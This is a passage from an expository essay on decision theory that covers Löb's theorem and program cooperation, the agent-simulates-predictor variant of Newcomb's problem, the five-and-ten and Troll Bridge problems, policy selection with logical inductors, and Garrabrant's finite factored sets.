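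1. Construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". The method is much the same as the one that gives a program its own source code.
2. Suppose S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then P" is provable too, because it is equivalent to S. Arithmetic can also check the proof of S, so "S is provable" is itself provable. Combining these gives a proof of P.
3. So if S is provable, P is provable. By our assumption, P is then true, which gives "if S is provable, then P".
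4. That statement is equivalent to S, so we have now proved S.
5. Since S is provable, P follows from the statement in step 3.

A FairBot that searched proofs of every length would never finish against an opponent that always takes. Critch therefore considered programs that search only proofs of up to k characters. He proved that two of these programs still give to each other if k is large enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since produced a computer-checked proof in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). No one yet knows how large k has to be, and Levine includes a version of this question in a list of open problems.

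The proof has at most k characters, which is tiny compared with the trace of the search for it, because the trace records every failed attempt. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are 50ᵏ strings of k characters, and a program that tries them one by one might go through a large share of them. Duclaux and colleagues note that a successful simulation also proves what the simulated program does. Löb's theorem has the advantage of giving the result without going through either run.

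The result depends on what the programs try to prove, much as Oesterheld's program depends on its default. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use, swapping the names of the two actions turns any proof into another proof of the same length. So if each of two programs takes only if it finds a proof that the other takes, and otherwise gives, both will take when k is large enough. Nothing about the payoffs leads the programs to the better result.

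The same symmetry settles the case where one program gives only if it can prove that the second gives, and the second takes only if it can prove that the first takes. The two programs must do opposite things. The first needs a proof that the second gives, so it can't give while the second takes. The first must therefore take, and the second must give.

A program that uses proof can also cooperate with one that uses simulation. Suppose the first program gives if it can prove that its own giving would imply the opponent's giving. The proof is easy against Oesterheld's program, which either gives by default or copies its opponent. Oesterheld wrote up the result in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

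### Which comes first, the proof or the choice

Critch imagines two FairBots on separate computers in separate rooms, printing their choices at the same moment. Before either prints, each finds a proof of what the other will print. No program can take from a FairBot that gives, because the FairBot gives only if it has a proof that its opponent will give. A causal argument still seems to favour printing "take", since neither printout can affect the other. As in Newcomb's problem, though, the benefit comes from a prediction the other party makes before the choice appears.

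In *Saving Time*, Garrabrant uses the same case to explain his view of logical time. He wants to say that the two programs' cooperation causes each other in a loop. One could remove the loop by giving each program its own ordering of events, but he thinks the loop is an important part of the structure. He suggests instead that an abstract proof of cooperation comes causally before the two actual program traces. The essay doesn't define "before", but his work on finite factored sets, described later, defines when one variable comes before another.

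I think the fact that both programs give is a better candidate for what comes "before" than clock time or a shared proof. This fact settles both choices and both payoffs, but it leaves out how many strings each program tried before it found a proof. "Before" can't refer to clock time, because each program starts running before it finds a proof. It can't refer to a shared proof either, because Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate even when they use different formal systems, so they may find different proofs.

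## An agent with more computing power than its predictor

Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem, called "agent simulates predictor", in which being able to run the predictor's program costs an agent $999,000. The predictor is too slow to run the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent is fast enough to run the predictor from start to finish while the opaque box is still shut.

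Suppose the agent follows updateless decision theory. It runs the predictor, learns the forecast, and then gives that forecast a probability of 1 whichever choice it is considering. It therefore takes both boxes, because doing so looks better by $1,000. The predictor can follow this argument without running the agent. It correctly concludes that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

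The same predictor could easily predict a program whose only instruction is "take one box", so that program would get $1,000,000.

This is surprising because updateless decision theory is supposed to handle an agent that knows the forecast. When both boxes are transparent, the agent follows the policy it would have chosen before looking inside. But in the usual versions of the theory, the agent disregards only what it has observed, not what it has calculated. If it calculates the forecast, it treats the result like any other mathematical fact and doesn't ask what it would have been wise to do before knowing it.

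### Two systems of axioms

Vladimir Slepnev wrote a formal version of the problem in 2011. The agent has more computing power than the predictor, but the predictor reasons from stronger axioms, so each can work out what the other will do. Two later models use the same idea. The agent does well in one and falls into Drescher's trap in the other.

The weaker axioms are those of Peano arithmetic, which the FairBots used. The stronger ones are those of ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice). They describe sets, or collections of things, from which mathematicians can construct the whole numbers and nearly all of ordinary mathematics. ZFC proves everything about whole numbers that Peano arithmetic does. It also proves that Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own soundness.

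Both models depend on a lemma. Let A be a program that returns either "one box" or "both boxes", and suppose ZFC has a short proof that A finishes within T steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof of this statement:

A takes one box if and only if arithmetic proves that A takes one box.

The length of the proof grows with the space it takes to write T, not with T itself. A limit of a million steps takes only seven digits to write.

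ZFC has to prove both directions of the statement. If arithmetic proves that A takes one box, then A does take one box, because ZFC proves that arithmetic is sound. If A takes one box, arithmetic can prove it by following A's program trace step by step until A finishes. ZFC only has to prove that arithmetic could do this for any program that finishes, so its proof doesn't have to include the trace.

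In the original argument, the length of the arithmetic proof was some fixed multiple of T. A commenter pointed out that it grows faster, because the proof must include, for each step, everything the program has stored so far. If a program stores one new symbol at every step, describing every stage of a 1,000-step run takes about half a million symbols. The commenter still expected the length to be at most some fixed power of T. The lemma still holds, since it requires only that the proof exists. The length would matter if the search for the proof had to stop after a certain number of symbols.

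### An agent that trusts its predictor

In the first model, the predictor searches through proofs in arithmetic, of any length, until it finds a proof that the agent takes one box or a proof that it takes both. It fills the opaque box in the first case and leaves it empty in the second. If neither proof exists, the box stays empty.

The agent searches only ZFC proofs of up to N characters, starting with the best payoff it could hope for:

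```
agent():
    for payoff in [$1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000, $0]:
        for each ZFC proof of up to N characters:
            if it proves "if the agent does X, it gets this payoff":
                return X
    return "both boxes"
```

This search may take very many steps, but it always ends, and the limit on the number of steps has a short description in ZFC, such as 50ᴺ. The lemma therefore applies to the agent. The predictor fills the box if and only if arithmetic proves that the agent takes one box, and by the lemma this happens if and only if the agent takes one box. So ZFC has short proofs that the agent gets $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both. If N is large enough, the agent's search covers both proofs.

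The agent first looks for a proof that some choice leads to $1,001,000. If it found a proof that taking both boxes does, it would take both boxes, and a proof in ZFC could show this by tracing the computation. ZFC would then prove both that the agent gets $1,001,000 and that it gets $1,000, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out a proof that taking one box leads to $1,001,000 or that taking both leads to $1,000,000. So if ZFC is consistent, the agent moves on to the second payoff on its list, finds a proof that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, and takes one box. Arithmetic can prove that it does so, and the predictor fills the box.

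This agent doesn't learn the forecast before choosing, but it proves that the forecast will match whatever it chooses. If it had also found a proof within its limit that the box was full, it could have proved that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and it would have taken both.

### An agent that simulates its predictor

The second model swaps the two systems. The predictor searches ZFC proofs of up to N characters, and the agent goes through its list of payoffs, searching for arithmetic proofs of any length. An ordinary program might search forever, so the model gives the agent an oracle that determines whether a search would fail.

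The predictor's search always ends, so this time the lemma applies to the predictor. Whatever the predictor does, arithmetic can prove it by going through the predictor's trace. There are two cases:

- If the predictor fills the box, arithmetic proves that the box is full, and therefore that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. The agent finds this proof on its first search and takes both boxes.
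- If the predictor leaves the box empty, arithmetic proves that too. The searches for $1,001,000 and $1,000,000 fail. The agent then finds a proof that taking both boxes leads to $1,000, and takes both.

The agent takes both boxes in either case, and the whole argument is short enough for the predictor to find in ZFC. The predictor proves that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

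| | Predictor's search | Agent's search | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Arithmetic, any length | ZFC, up to N characters | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Second model | ZFC, up to N characters | Arithmetic, any length | Both boxes | $1,000 |

The models differ in both axioms and computing power, so comparing them doesn't show which difference lowers the agent's payoff. A cleaner comparison is to keep the second predictor but pair it with the one-instruction agent that always takes one box. ZFC has a very short proof of what that agent does, so the predictor fills the box, and the agent gets a thousand times as much as the agent that can search every proof in arithmetic.

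The results also don't depend on one party having a limited search. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's in which both parties have oracles, one more powerful than the other. An ordinary halting oracle can tell whether any program will finish. A second-level oracle can answer similar questions about programs that use a halting oracle. If the agent has ZFC and the weaker oracle while the predictor has the stronger one, the agent takes one box and gets the million. If they swap, the agent takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty.

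A commenter also pointed out that in the second model, Peano arithmetic can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent can't prove that the predictor's conclusions about it will be true. Arguably, an agent with no reason to trust its predictor is right to take both boxes. The commenter was still uneasy, because the agent proves that taking one box leads to nothing but doesn't prove that it leads to a million. An agent with no way to judge what one-boxing would lead to might be expected to prove both statements or neither.

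### The five-and-ten problem

The agent in these models compares its options using if-then statements, and in ordinary logic an if-then statement is true whenever the "if" part is false. Once an agent has proved that it will take both boxes, it can also prove that if it takes one box it gets nothing, or a million dollars, or ten million. An agent that has proved what it will do can therefore badly misjudge its other options.

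The five-and-ten problem is a small example. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", then takes the bill with the larger payoff. One such statement is "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0". If the agent finds a proof of this, it takes the five. The first half of the statement is then true, and so is the second half, because the agent doesn't take the ten. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. If the agent finds this proof before a more sensible one, it takes the $5 bill without having proved anything false.

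The agent in the two models avoids this mistake because it starts with the best payoff and acts as soon as it finds a proof. Offered the two bills, it would look for a way to get $10, find that taking the ten leads to $10, and take it. Some other designs apply the defiant program's trick to the agent's own proofs by making the agent do anything it can prove it won't do. If the axioms are sound, the agent can never prove in advance that it will reject an option.

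Neither remedy solves the agent-simulates-predictor problem. The harmful proof in that problem is about what the predictor does, and an agent with enough computing power can always find it by running the predictor. A reader of Slepnev's post suggested that the agent might also prove that using any proof above a certain length would earn it only $1,000. The agent could prove this, but it wouldn't help, because the formal theory had no rule for ignoring a long proof once the agent had found it. Slepnev thought the existing versions of updateless decision theory failed because they contained no concept of stopping thinking.

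### Choosing a policy before thinking further

Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, suggested that the agent should commit itself early in its deliberation. His agent uses a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which simulated traders bet on statements. The prices serve as probabilities, and they improve as the market runs longer.

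Suppose the agent has time to run the market for n rounds. It first runs only f(n) rounds, a much smaller number. Using its beliefs at that point, it chooses a policy, a program that takes the market's final state and returns an action. It then runs the remaining rounds and takes the action the policy returns. For example, if n is a million and f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent chooses its policy after about 20 rounds.

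The predictor also runs a market, but for g(n) rounds, which is fewer than n, so the agent can still find out exactly what the predictor will do. But if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor has time to repeat the agent's choice of policy and respond to it. The agent doesn't yet know the forecast when it makes that choice, so it can still see that a one-boxing policy goes with a full box.

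The best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. If the predictor puts in the million whenever it thinks the chance of one-boxing is at least 95%, the agent can take one box just over 95% of the time and expect nearly $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to that chance, the agent should always take one box, because lowering the chance by one percentage point would cost it $10,000 and gain it $10.

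In this solution, the predictor's forecast depends only on the agent's first f(n) rounds, so it leaves out everything the agent calculates later, including the forecast itself. This is close to what Garrabrant proposed, because the predictor responds to an early, less detailed part of the agent's computation. The forecast can be correct because the agent doesn't change its chosen policy when it learns more.

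Demski called the method a "dirty trick" that provides no insight, because the result depends entirely on choosing f well. The agent must wait until its beliefs are reasonably sensible but choose before it learns the fact it would be better off ignoring, and the method doesn't specify when that is. Richard Ngo asked in a comment whether the agent could use an even earlier state of the market to decide how to use the later ones. Martín Soto replied that an extra stage gives some protection against learning too much but makes silly choices more likely at the earliest stage. He thinks no general solution exists, because what makes a state too early or too late is just how much information it has taken in.

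The method handles the five-and-ten problem by exploration. The agent occasionally picks a policy at random, so it eventually tries the $10 bill and finds out what it is worth. But exploration causes a different failure in a problem named Troll Bridge. An agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge, unless it crosses because it is exploring, in which case a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0. It would then cross only when exploring, so crossing would lead to 0. So if the claim is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem again makes it provable. Once the agent finds the proof, it crosses only when exploring and gets 0 each time, as it proved it would.

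A smaller f(n) only delays this, since any f that keeps growing will eventually give the agent time to find the proof. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it. Christiano suggested considering what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth really wanted to cross. Demski expected that trader to lose its money as soon as a proof that crossing was bad reached the market, at least if proved statements immediately get a probability of 1 there, but he agreed that someone should check.

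### Is the problem fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares defended Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor responds only to the decision it forecasts. Chris Leong, in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, doubts that this defence holds if the predictor is weak. Such a predictor can forecast an agent correctly only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough, so the algorithm affects the payoff.

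The second proof model supports Leong. An agent might do a very long calculation and take one box if the answer is even. If the answer is even but no proof of this fits within N characters, the predictor proves nothing about the agent and leaves the box empty, so the agent takes one box and gets nothing. The one-instruction agent also takes one box, but it gets a million, only because the proof of its choice is short enough.

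One reply to Leong considers a long series of such problems, in which each agent and predictor can simulate all the earlier ones. If the predictor is a logical inductor, it will learn to forecast any policy that the agents consistently follow, whatever their source code. The payoff then depends only on the policy, and the problem looks fair. This is a good defence of the problem over many rounds, but in a single round an agent can still lose the million because its choice is hard to prove.

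Some critics have gone further and said that a weak predictor is no better than a rock with "both boxes" written on it. The writing on the rock doesn't depend on the agent, so the agent has nothing to gain by taking one box. But a rock would leave the box empty for the one-instruction agent, whereas the predictor in the second model fills it because it reasons about the particular agent it faces.

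Another reply is that the problem matters because it resembles bargaining. Suppose two players each write down a share of $10, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than $10. Two equally clever players might settle on $5 each. But a weaker player facing a much stronger one can demand $9, expecting the stronger player to foresee this and settle for $1. The stronger player does worse because it can predict its opponent and will respond to what it learns. Leong accepts that such situations are real, but thinks an agent designed to do well in them will do worse elsewhere. Someone answered that an agent could avoid this by identifying the kind of problem it faced before choosing a decision theory to suit it. In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, though, the agent would have to identify the problem early enough for the predictor to follow its reasoning.

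### Can the weaker party predict the stronger one?

Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematics of learning agents, objects to how the problem is set up. An agent with far more computing power than its predictor can work out the prediction and do the opposite. Kosoy therefore doesn't think we can assume both that the agent has this advantage and that the predictor is likely to be right on the first attempt.

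Demski replied that the agent has no special reason to use this ability, so the predictor has no reason to expect it to. The second proof model also doesn't need to assume that the predictor is accurate, because the proof shows that it forecasts this particular agent correctly. Kosoy's objection does apply to the broader claim that stronger axioms will generally make up for a lack of computing power. PA+1 is Peano arithmetic with an extra axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent, PA+2 adds an axiom stating that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that even PA+100 can't always forecast an updateless agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic.

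Kosoy also asks how the agent could know that the predictor is reliable. A realistic agent has to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors. If the predictor forecasts from the agent's past choices, the agent will learn that taking one box now leads to a full box later, and will settle on one-boxing. If the predictor examines only the agent's source code, the agent will settle on two-boxing.

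Demski pointed out that an agent might care so little about the future that taking both boxes would still be better each time. If the predictor simply expects the agent to repeat its last choice, one-boxing costs $1,000 now and gains $1,000,000 at the next meeting. This is worthwhile unless a dollar at the next meeting is worth less to the agent than a tenth of a cent today. Kosoy thinks an agent this impatient should take both boxes, because that is what it prefers. Demski disagreed, because the agent would have done better, even in the first round, if it had been a predictable one-boxer.

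Their exchange ended with two ways for an agent to learn when to stop calculating. In Demski's version, the agent spends the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller problems chosen at random. It can discover that in some of them it does better by deciding early, while a slower predictor can still follow its reasoning. If it discovers this too late, as it might, taking both boxes is probably the best it can do.

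In Kosoy's version, the agent faces the predictor repeatedly, and the predictor tries to simulate it at the start of each round. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs a program that needs too much computing power for the predictor to copy. The agent can then learn that if it avoids such programs and takes one box, it will find the box full. It could also learn exactly how the predictor works, but that knowledge alone would guarantee it only $1,000. It therefore settles on one-boxing and on programs the predictor can copy. The agent still has the computing power to simulate the predictor, but has learned that doing so would earn it less money.

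### A match the agent can establish and use

A recent proposal, pragmatic functional decision theory, focuses on what the agent can find out about the link between its choice and the forecast. The agent first works out what causal decision theory recommends, then searches for processes in the world that match its own decision-making. For each one, it calculates how well it could do if its choice also determined what that process did, allowing for the chance that the match isn't real. If the best of these plans beats the causal one, the agent adopts it. Otherwise, it follows the causal recommendation.

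Two processes match if a reversible relabelling of inputs and outputs turns one into the other. The philosopher William MacAskill imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. He thought there was no fact of the matter about whether the two run the same algorithm. Under the pragmatic theory, the agent needn't settle this, because anyone who swaps the signs can use one calculator to predict the other. A partial match is enough if it covers the decision that matters. An agent can look for a match by comparing source code, searching for inputs on which the two processes differ, or testing the predictor's record in randomised trials.

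The theory's advice changes with the strength of the predictor:

| Predictor | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from nationality alone | Both boxes | The agent's choice has no bearing on its nationality |
| A perceptive person with good instincts | Usually both boxes | The person can detect only some of what the agent intends |
| Simulates the agent | One box | The simulated agent makes the same choice |
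| Simulates an agent that can tell whether it is in a simulation | One box if simulated, both if real | The simulation leads the predictor to fill the box |

MacAskill objected that functional decision theory must switch abruptly from two-boxing to one-boxing at some point as predictors become more sophisticated. The pragmatic theory does have several such switches, which occur where a match that the agent can use appears or changes.

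The advice about the perceptive person is hard to reconcile with the third step. Suppose the agent would otherwise give the box an even chance of being full, and let m be the probability that the person's forecast really does match its choice. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × m + $500,000 × (1 − m), and the causal plan is worth $501,000, so one-boxing is better if m is above 0.002, or one in 500. A person with good instincts would seem to offer a better chance of a match than that. A defender of the theory could reply that a partly reliable forecast isn't a match at all, but the theory would then need a rule for how unreliable a match can be.

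The last row of the table resembles agent simulates predictor in that the agent outclasses its predictor, but the payoffs are very different. The agent in the table gets $1,001,000 because its predictor relies on a simulation that the agent can recognise. Drescher's predictor reasons about what kind of agent it is facing, without running a simulation. It can foresee that an agent with this plan will take both boxes in reality, so it leaves the opaque box empty. To get the million from Drescher's predictor, the agent would have to establish the match and settle on one box before it calculated the forecast. The theory's four steps don't limit how much the agent calculates along the way, so an agent that follows them could still learn the forecast too soon.

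## Finite factored sets, a way to place the prediction before the choice

Demski's solution to the agent-simulates-predictor problem works because the prediction depends only on an early part of the agent's thinking. Garrabrant's theory of finite factored sets defines "early" precisely. Under his definition, a coarse description of something never comes later than a finer one, so a prediction can come before the choice it predicts. He gave up causal graphs, the usual way of showing what depends on what, to get this result.

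### Coarse copies in a causal graph

In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal graphs, each variable has a node, and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. The arrows can't form a loop. Suppose we draw Newcomb's problem with one node for the agent's full program trace and another for the bit that records whether it takes one box or two. The trace determines the bit, so the natural arrow runs from the trace to the bit. In *Saving Time*, Garrabrant points out that this is the wrong direction for his purposes, because he wants an abstract version of the action to come before the predictor fills the boxes and the detailed version to come later.

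If we instead draw a path from the bit to the trace, the trace still determines the bit, so we can add a second copy of the bit after the trace. The two copies always have the same value, so swapping them changes no probability, and we could not tell from any data which one belongs at the start.

Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, make the difficulty exact. Their example uses a list of numbers, the mean of the list, and a noisy measurement of the mean. In Newcomb's problem, the trace can play the part of the list, the choice the part of the mean, and a fallible forecast the part of the measurement. Suppose the forecast depends only on the choice and on luck. Then:

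- if we know the choice, the trace tells us nothing more about the forecast;
- if we know the trace, the choice tells us nothing more about the forecast, because we could already work out the choice;
- if we know neither, learning them does tell us something about the forecast.

D-separation, the standard rule for reading independence off a causal graph, checks whether the known variables block every path between two others. Under this rule, any graph that implies both independences in the list also implies that the forecast is independent of the trace and choice together. So no causal graph can represent all three facts.

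Some researchers still use graphs but change the separation test or the kinds of edges allowed. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) uses a separation test that also treats as known any variable determined by the known ones. Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb’s Paradox*, adds an undirected edge between the agent's action and the prediction. A causal agent cuts the arrows into its action but leaves this edge in place, so setting the action to "one box" also sets the prediction, and the agent takes one box.

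In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant said that if he had to use graphs, he would also join an event to the agent's model of it with an undirected edge, which shows that two variables match without putting them in order. He chose instead to "throw all the graphs away".

### Worlds, factors and histories

A finite factored set starts with a finite set of possible worlds. As before, a variable is a partition of these worlds, with one part for each value. For example, if someone draws a card from an ordinary pack, there are 52 possible worlds. Suit divides them into four parts, and colour, which is coarser, divides them into two.

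A factorisation is a set of partitions, called factors, such that if we choose one part from each, exactly one world belongs to all the parts we chose. Each factor must have more than one part. Suit and rank factorise the pack, because every combination of a suit and a rank describes exactly one card. Suit and colour don't, because there are no black hearts and thirteen red ones.

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. If the factors are suit and rank, the history of colour contains only suit. The history of "is it a king?" contains only rank, and the history of "is it the ace of spades?" contains both.

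Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common, as with colour and "is it a king?". One variable is before another if every factor in its history is also in the other's history. It is strictly before the other if the other's history contains at least one more factor. Colour is therefore strictly before "is it the ace of spades?".

This ordering doesn't always match the order in which someone could find things out. If we learn that the card is a seven, we know it isn't the ace of spades before we know its colour. Garrabrant told AXRP that stopping early doesn't count, because we have to specify in advance all the factors we will use.

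### Why a coarser variable is never later

The definition of history assumes that each variable has a single smallest set of factors that determines it. To check this, suppose that two sets of factors, C and D, each determine a variable X. We need to show that the factors common to C and D also determine X.

Take two worlds, s and t, that agree on every factor that C and D share. Because every combination of factor values is possible, there is a world u that matches s on all the factors in C and t on all the others. X has the same value in u and s, since they agree on C, and the same value in u and t, since they agree on D. So X has the same value in s and t, which means that the shared factors determine X. In a finite set, we can keep removing unnecessary factors until only the history remains.

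If X is coarser than Y, anything that determines Y also determines X. The history of Y therefore determines X, so it must contain the history of X. By definition, this means that X is before Y.

This also removes the problem of the two interchangeable copies. Two copies of the same bit divide the worlds in the same way, so they are a single partition with a single history rather than two variables that could be swapped.

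A coarser variable is never later than a finer one, but it may not be strictly earlier. Colour is coarser than suit, yet when suit and rank are the factors, colour and suit have the same history. If we instead factorise the pack by colour, rank, and whether the suit is major (spades or hearts) or minor, colour is strictly before suit. The order therefore depends on which factors we treat as basic, even though the cards are the same. There can be many factorisations to choose from. Garrabrant counts four for a set of four worlds, 61 for six and 1,681 for eight.

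### Two transparent boxes as a factored set

The following example uses Garrabrant's definitions but isn't his. Suppose both boxes are transparent and a perfect predictor follows Gary Drescher's rule: it fills the large box if and only if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The possible worlds are the agent's four policies. The factors are its response to a full box and its response to an empty one, and each combination of responses gives exactly one policy.

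| World | Response to a full box | Response to an empty box | Prediction | Actual choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | one | one | one | one | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | both | both | both | both | $1,000 |
| Conformist | one | both | one | one | $1,000,000 |
| Rebel | both | one | both | one | $0 |

The prediction has only the response to a full box in its history, while the actual choice has both responses. The choice depends on the response to an empty box because the two-boxer and the rebel differ only in that response and choose differently. It also depends on the response to a full box, since the two-boxer and the conformist differ only in that response and choose differently. So the prediction is strictly before the choice.

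The prediction is a coarser version of the policy, or of the whole outcome if that includes both the contents of the box and what the agent takes, but it still isn't a coarser version of the choice. Garrabrant's general result therefore shows only that the prediction comes no later than the policy or the outcome. To show that it comes before the choice, we had to compare the histories of the prediction and the choice directly.

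With an opaque box, the agent has only one response, so there are two worlds and one factor. The prediction and the choice are the same partition, so each is weakly before the other and neither is strictly before. This matches Garrabrant's answer to Filan that with a hidden, perfect prediction there is one variable at one point in logical time.

A causal decision theorist compares the two acts while keeping the forecast fixed, which the two-world model doesn't allow. That comparison needs all four cells of the original payoff table as worlds, with the forecast and the act as separate factors. But factors are independent in every probability distribution that the theory of finite factored sets allows. If the forecast is independent of the act, a predictor that is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers can be right only half the time. To preserve the predictor's record of accuracy,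 a causal decision theorist would have to add something that influences both the agent and the forecast, such as Neal's categories. Finite factored sets can represent that model too, so they don't settle how many boxes to take.

### Changing the choice and nothing else

The table also shows why it can be hard to say what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently. Garrabrant calls a variable "counterfactable" if its value fixes every factor in its history. We can change such a variable and know exactly which world results.

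The prediction in the table passes this test because it is the same partition as the response to a full box, but the actual choice doesn't pass. Suppose we ask what a two-boxer would have received if it had taken one box. If we change its response to a full box, it becomes a conformist and gets $1,000,000. If we change its response to an empty box, it becomes a rebel and gets nothing. Both changes result in taking one box, so the question has no answer until we say which response we change. People who disagree about the transparent problem are often changing different responses.

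### A box that tracks the actual choice

The example depends on Drescher's rule. Under the other common rule, the box is full exactly when the agent actually takes one box. There are again four consistent worlds, none with a rebel: a one-boxer with a full box, a two-boxer with an empty box, a conformist with a full box, and a conformist with an empty box.

The agent's two responses no longer factorise these worlds, because a factorisation needs exactly one world for every combination of responses. The conformist's pair of responses describes two worlds, and the rebel's describes none. We therefore can't use the agent's responses to define a history for the prediction.

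One of the other factorisations has two factors, whether the box is full and whether the agent is a conformist. Each of the four combinations occurs exactly once. This makes the contents of the box a basic fact, and the agent's response to a full box depends on both factors, so the contents come strictly before that response. That is reasonable for a predictor that steers conformists by choosing what to show them, but odd for an agent whose policy is supposed to determine what the predictor does. The definitions alone don't determine which factorisation to use.

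### Predictors that make mistakes

Modeling a fallible predictor requires another factor, for whether the predictor is right this time. With an opaque box, the history of the choice contains only the factor for the agent's response. The history of the prediction contains both factors, so the choice comes strictly before the prediction.

With two transparent boxes and Drescher's rule, the forecast depends on luck and the response to a full box. The actual choice also depends on the response to an empty box, since luck can affect which box the agent sees. The forecast therefore comes strictly before the choice.

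| | Opaque box | Two transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | Forecast and choice are one variable | Forecast is strictly before choice |
| Fallible predictor | Choice is strictly before forecast | Forecast is strictly before choice |

In these models, letting the agent see the forecast puts it strictly before the choice, but making the predictor more accurate never does. In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant also excluded noisy predictions from his claim about coarse models, saying he wouldn't expect an arrow from a noisy approximation of an event to the event itself.

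We can sometimes work out the order from statistics alone. The theory's main theorem says that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. If we observe that two variables are independent, we can guess that they are orthogonal. Garrabrant uses this to order two bits in the talk slides *Finite Factored Sets*, and the same proof applies to an opaque box.

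Suppose a predictor is right for 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, and 60% of agents take one box. Whether the predictor is right, which we call "success", is then independent of the choice, and we treat the two as orthogonal.

1. The forecast and success together determine the choice. Every factor in the choice's history must therefore be in the history of the forecast or of success.
2. The choice has no factors in common with success, so all its factors are in the forecast's history. The choice is before the forecast.
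3. The choice and the forecast together determine success. If they had the same history, all of success's factors would be in the choice's history. But the choice and success have no factors in common, so success would have an empty history and never vary.
4. Success does vary, because the predictor is sometimes wrong. So the choice is strictly before the forecast.

The method fails if exactly half of agents take one box. Success is then independent of the forecast as well as the choice, so the same proof puts the forecast strictly before the choice. This is a contradiction, so no finite factored set fits these statistics. If 60% of agents take one box, success depends on the forecast, since forecasts of one-boxing are right 93% of the time and forecasts of two-boxing 86%, and there is no contradiction.

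Garrabrant describes the same difficulty for four equally likely worlds. We can divide them into pairs in three ways, and any two of these partitions are independent, but together they determine the third. He expects such cases to occur often when an agent assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. One remedy he suggested on the AXRP podcast is to combine a factored set with rules about which parts or factors we can swap, but he hadn't developed it.

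Neal's category predictor causes a more practical problem. Its forecast doesn't depend on the choice, but the proof would put the choice before the forecast. This is because the predictor randomises to be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, which makes its success independent of the choice. That independence comes from a carefully chosen amount of randomness, and the method wrongly treats it as part of the causal structure.

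### What it takes to observe a full box

An agent with transparent boxes can look at a million dollars. Under Garrabrant's definition, it still doesn't "observe" that the box is full. His definition concerns what an agent can safely assume while it compares its options. Let A be the options open to the agent, E a possible fact, and W everything the agent cares about. The agent observes E if it meets two conditions:

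- A is orthogonal to whether E holds.
- If E doesn't hold, A is orthogonal to W.

In other words, the agent's choice can't affect whether E is true, and if E is false, the choice makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. The agent can therefore decide as though E were true, even though the definition doesn't require E to be true.

For the second condition, we need histories that apply only to worlds where E is false. Ruling out worlds can connect factors that were previously separate. If we toss two coins and keep only the cases where they match, the result of one coin reveals the other. A history under a condition therefore has to include any factors that the condition connects, so each coin's history here includes both coins.

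Suppose instead that a coin toss determines whether the million is there. Garrabrant and colleagues give a recipe that turns any causal graph into a factored set, with a separate factor for how a variable responds to each combination of its direct causes. Here it gives three factors: the coin, the agent's response to a full box and its response to an empty one. The response to a full box, A, is orthogonal to the coin. If the box is empty, A is also orthogonal to the payoff, which then depends only on the response to an empty box. So the agent does observe that the box is full, and it should take both boxes.

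If a perfect predictor that follows Drescher's rule replaces the coin, the agent's response to a full box determines whether the box is full, so A isn't orthogonal to E. The agent still meets the other condition, because if the box is empty, the agent's response to a full box must be "both", and a variable with only one possible value can't affect anything.

A different problem, Vladimir Nesov's "counterfactual mugging", fails the other condition. A predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent a larger sum, but only if it expects the agent would have paid on tails. The agent's policy can't affect the coin, but its policy for tails affects its payoff on heads, so the agent doesn't count as observing that the coin landed tails. Likewise, Alice in the earlier example doesn't count as observing that her card is low, because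 her policy for showing low cards affects what Bob infers from a hidden card.

A two-boxer can object that the definition assumes what it is supposed to show, because nothing the agent does after the box is filled can remove the million. The agent doesn't satisfy the definition because A is a response that the predictor takes into account, not a hand movement after the box is filled. The definition makes this disagreement precise, but it doesn't give a two-boxer a reason to change sides.

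### When lost detail matters

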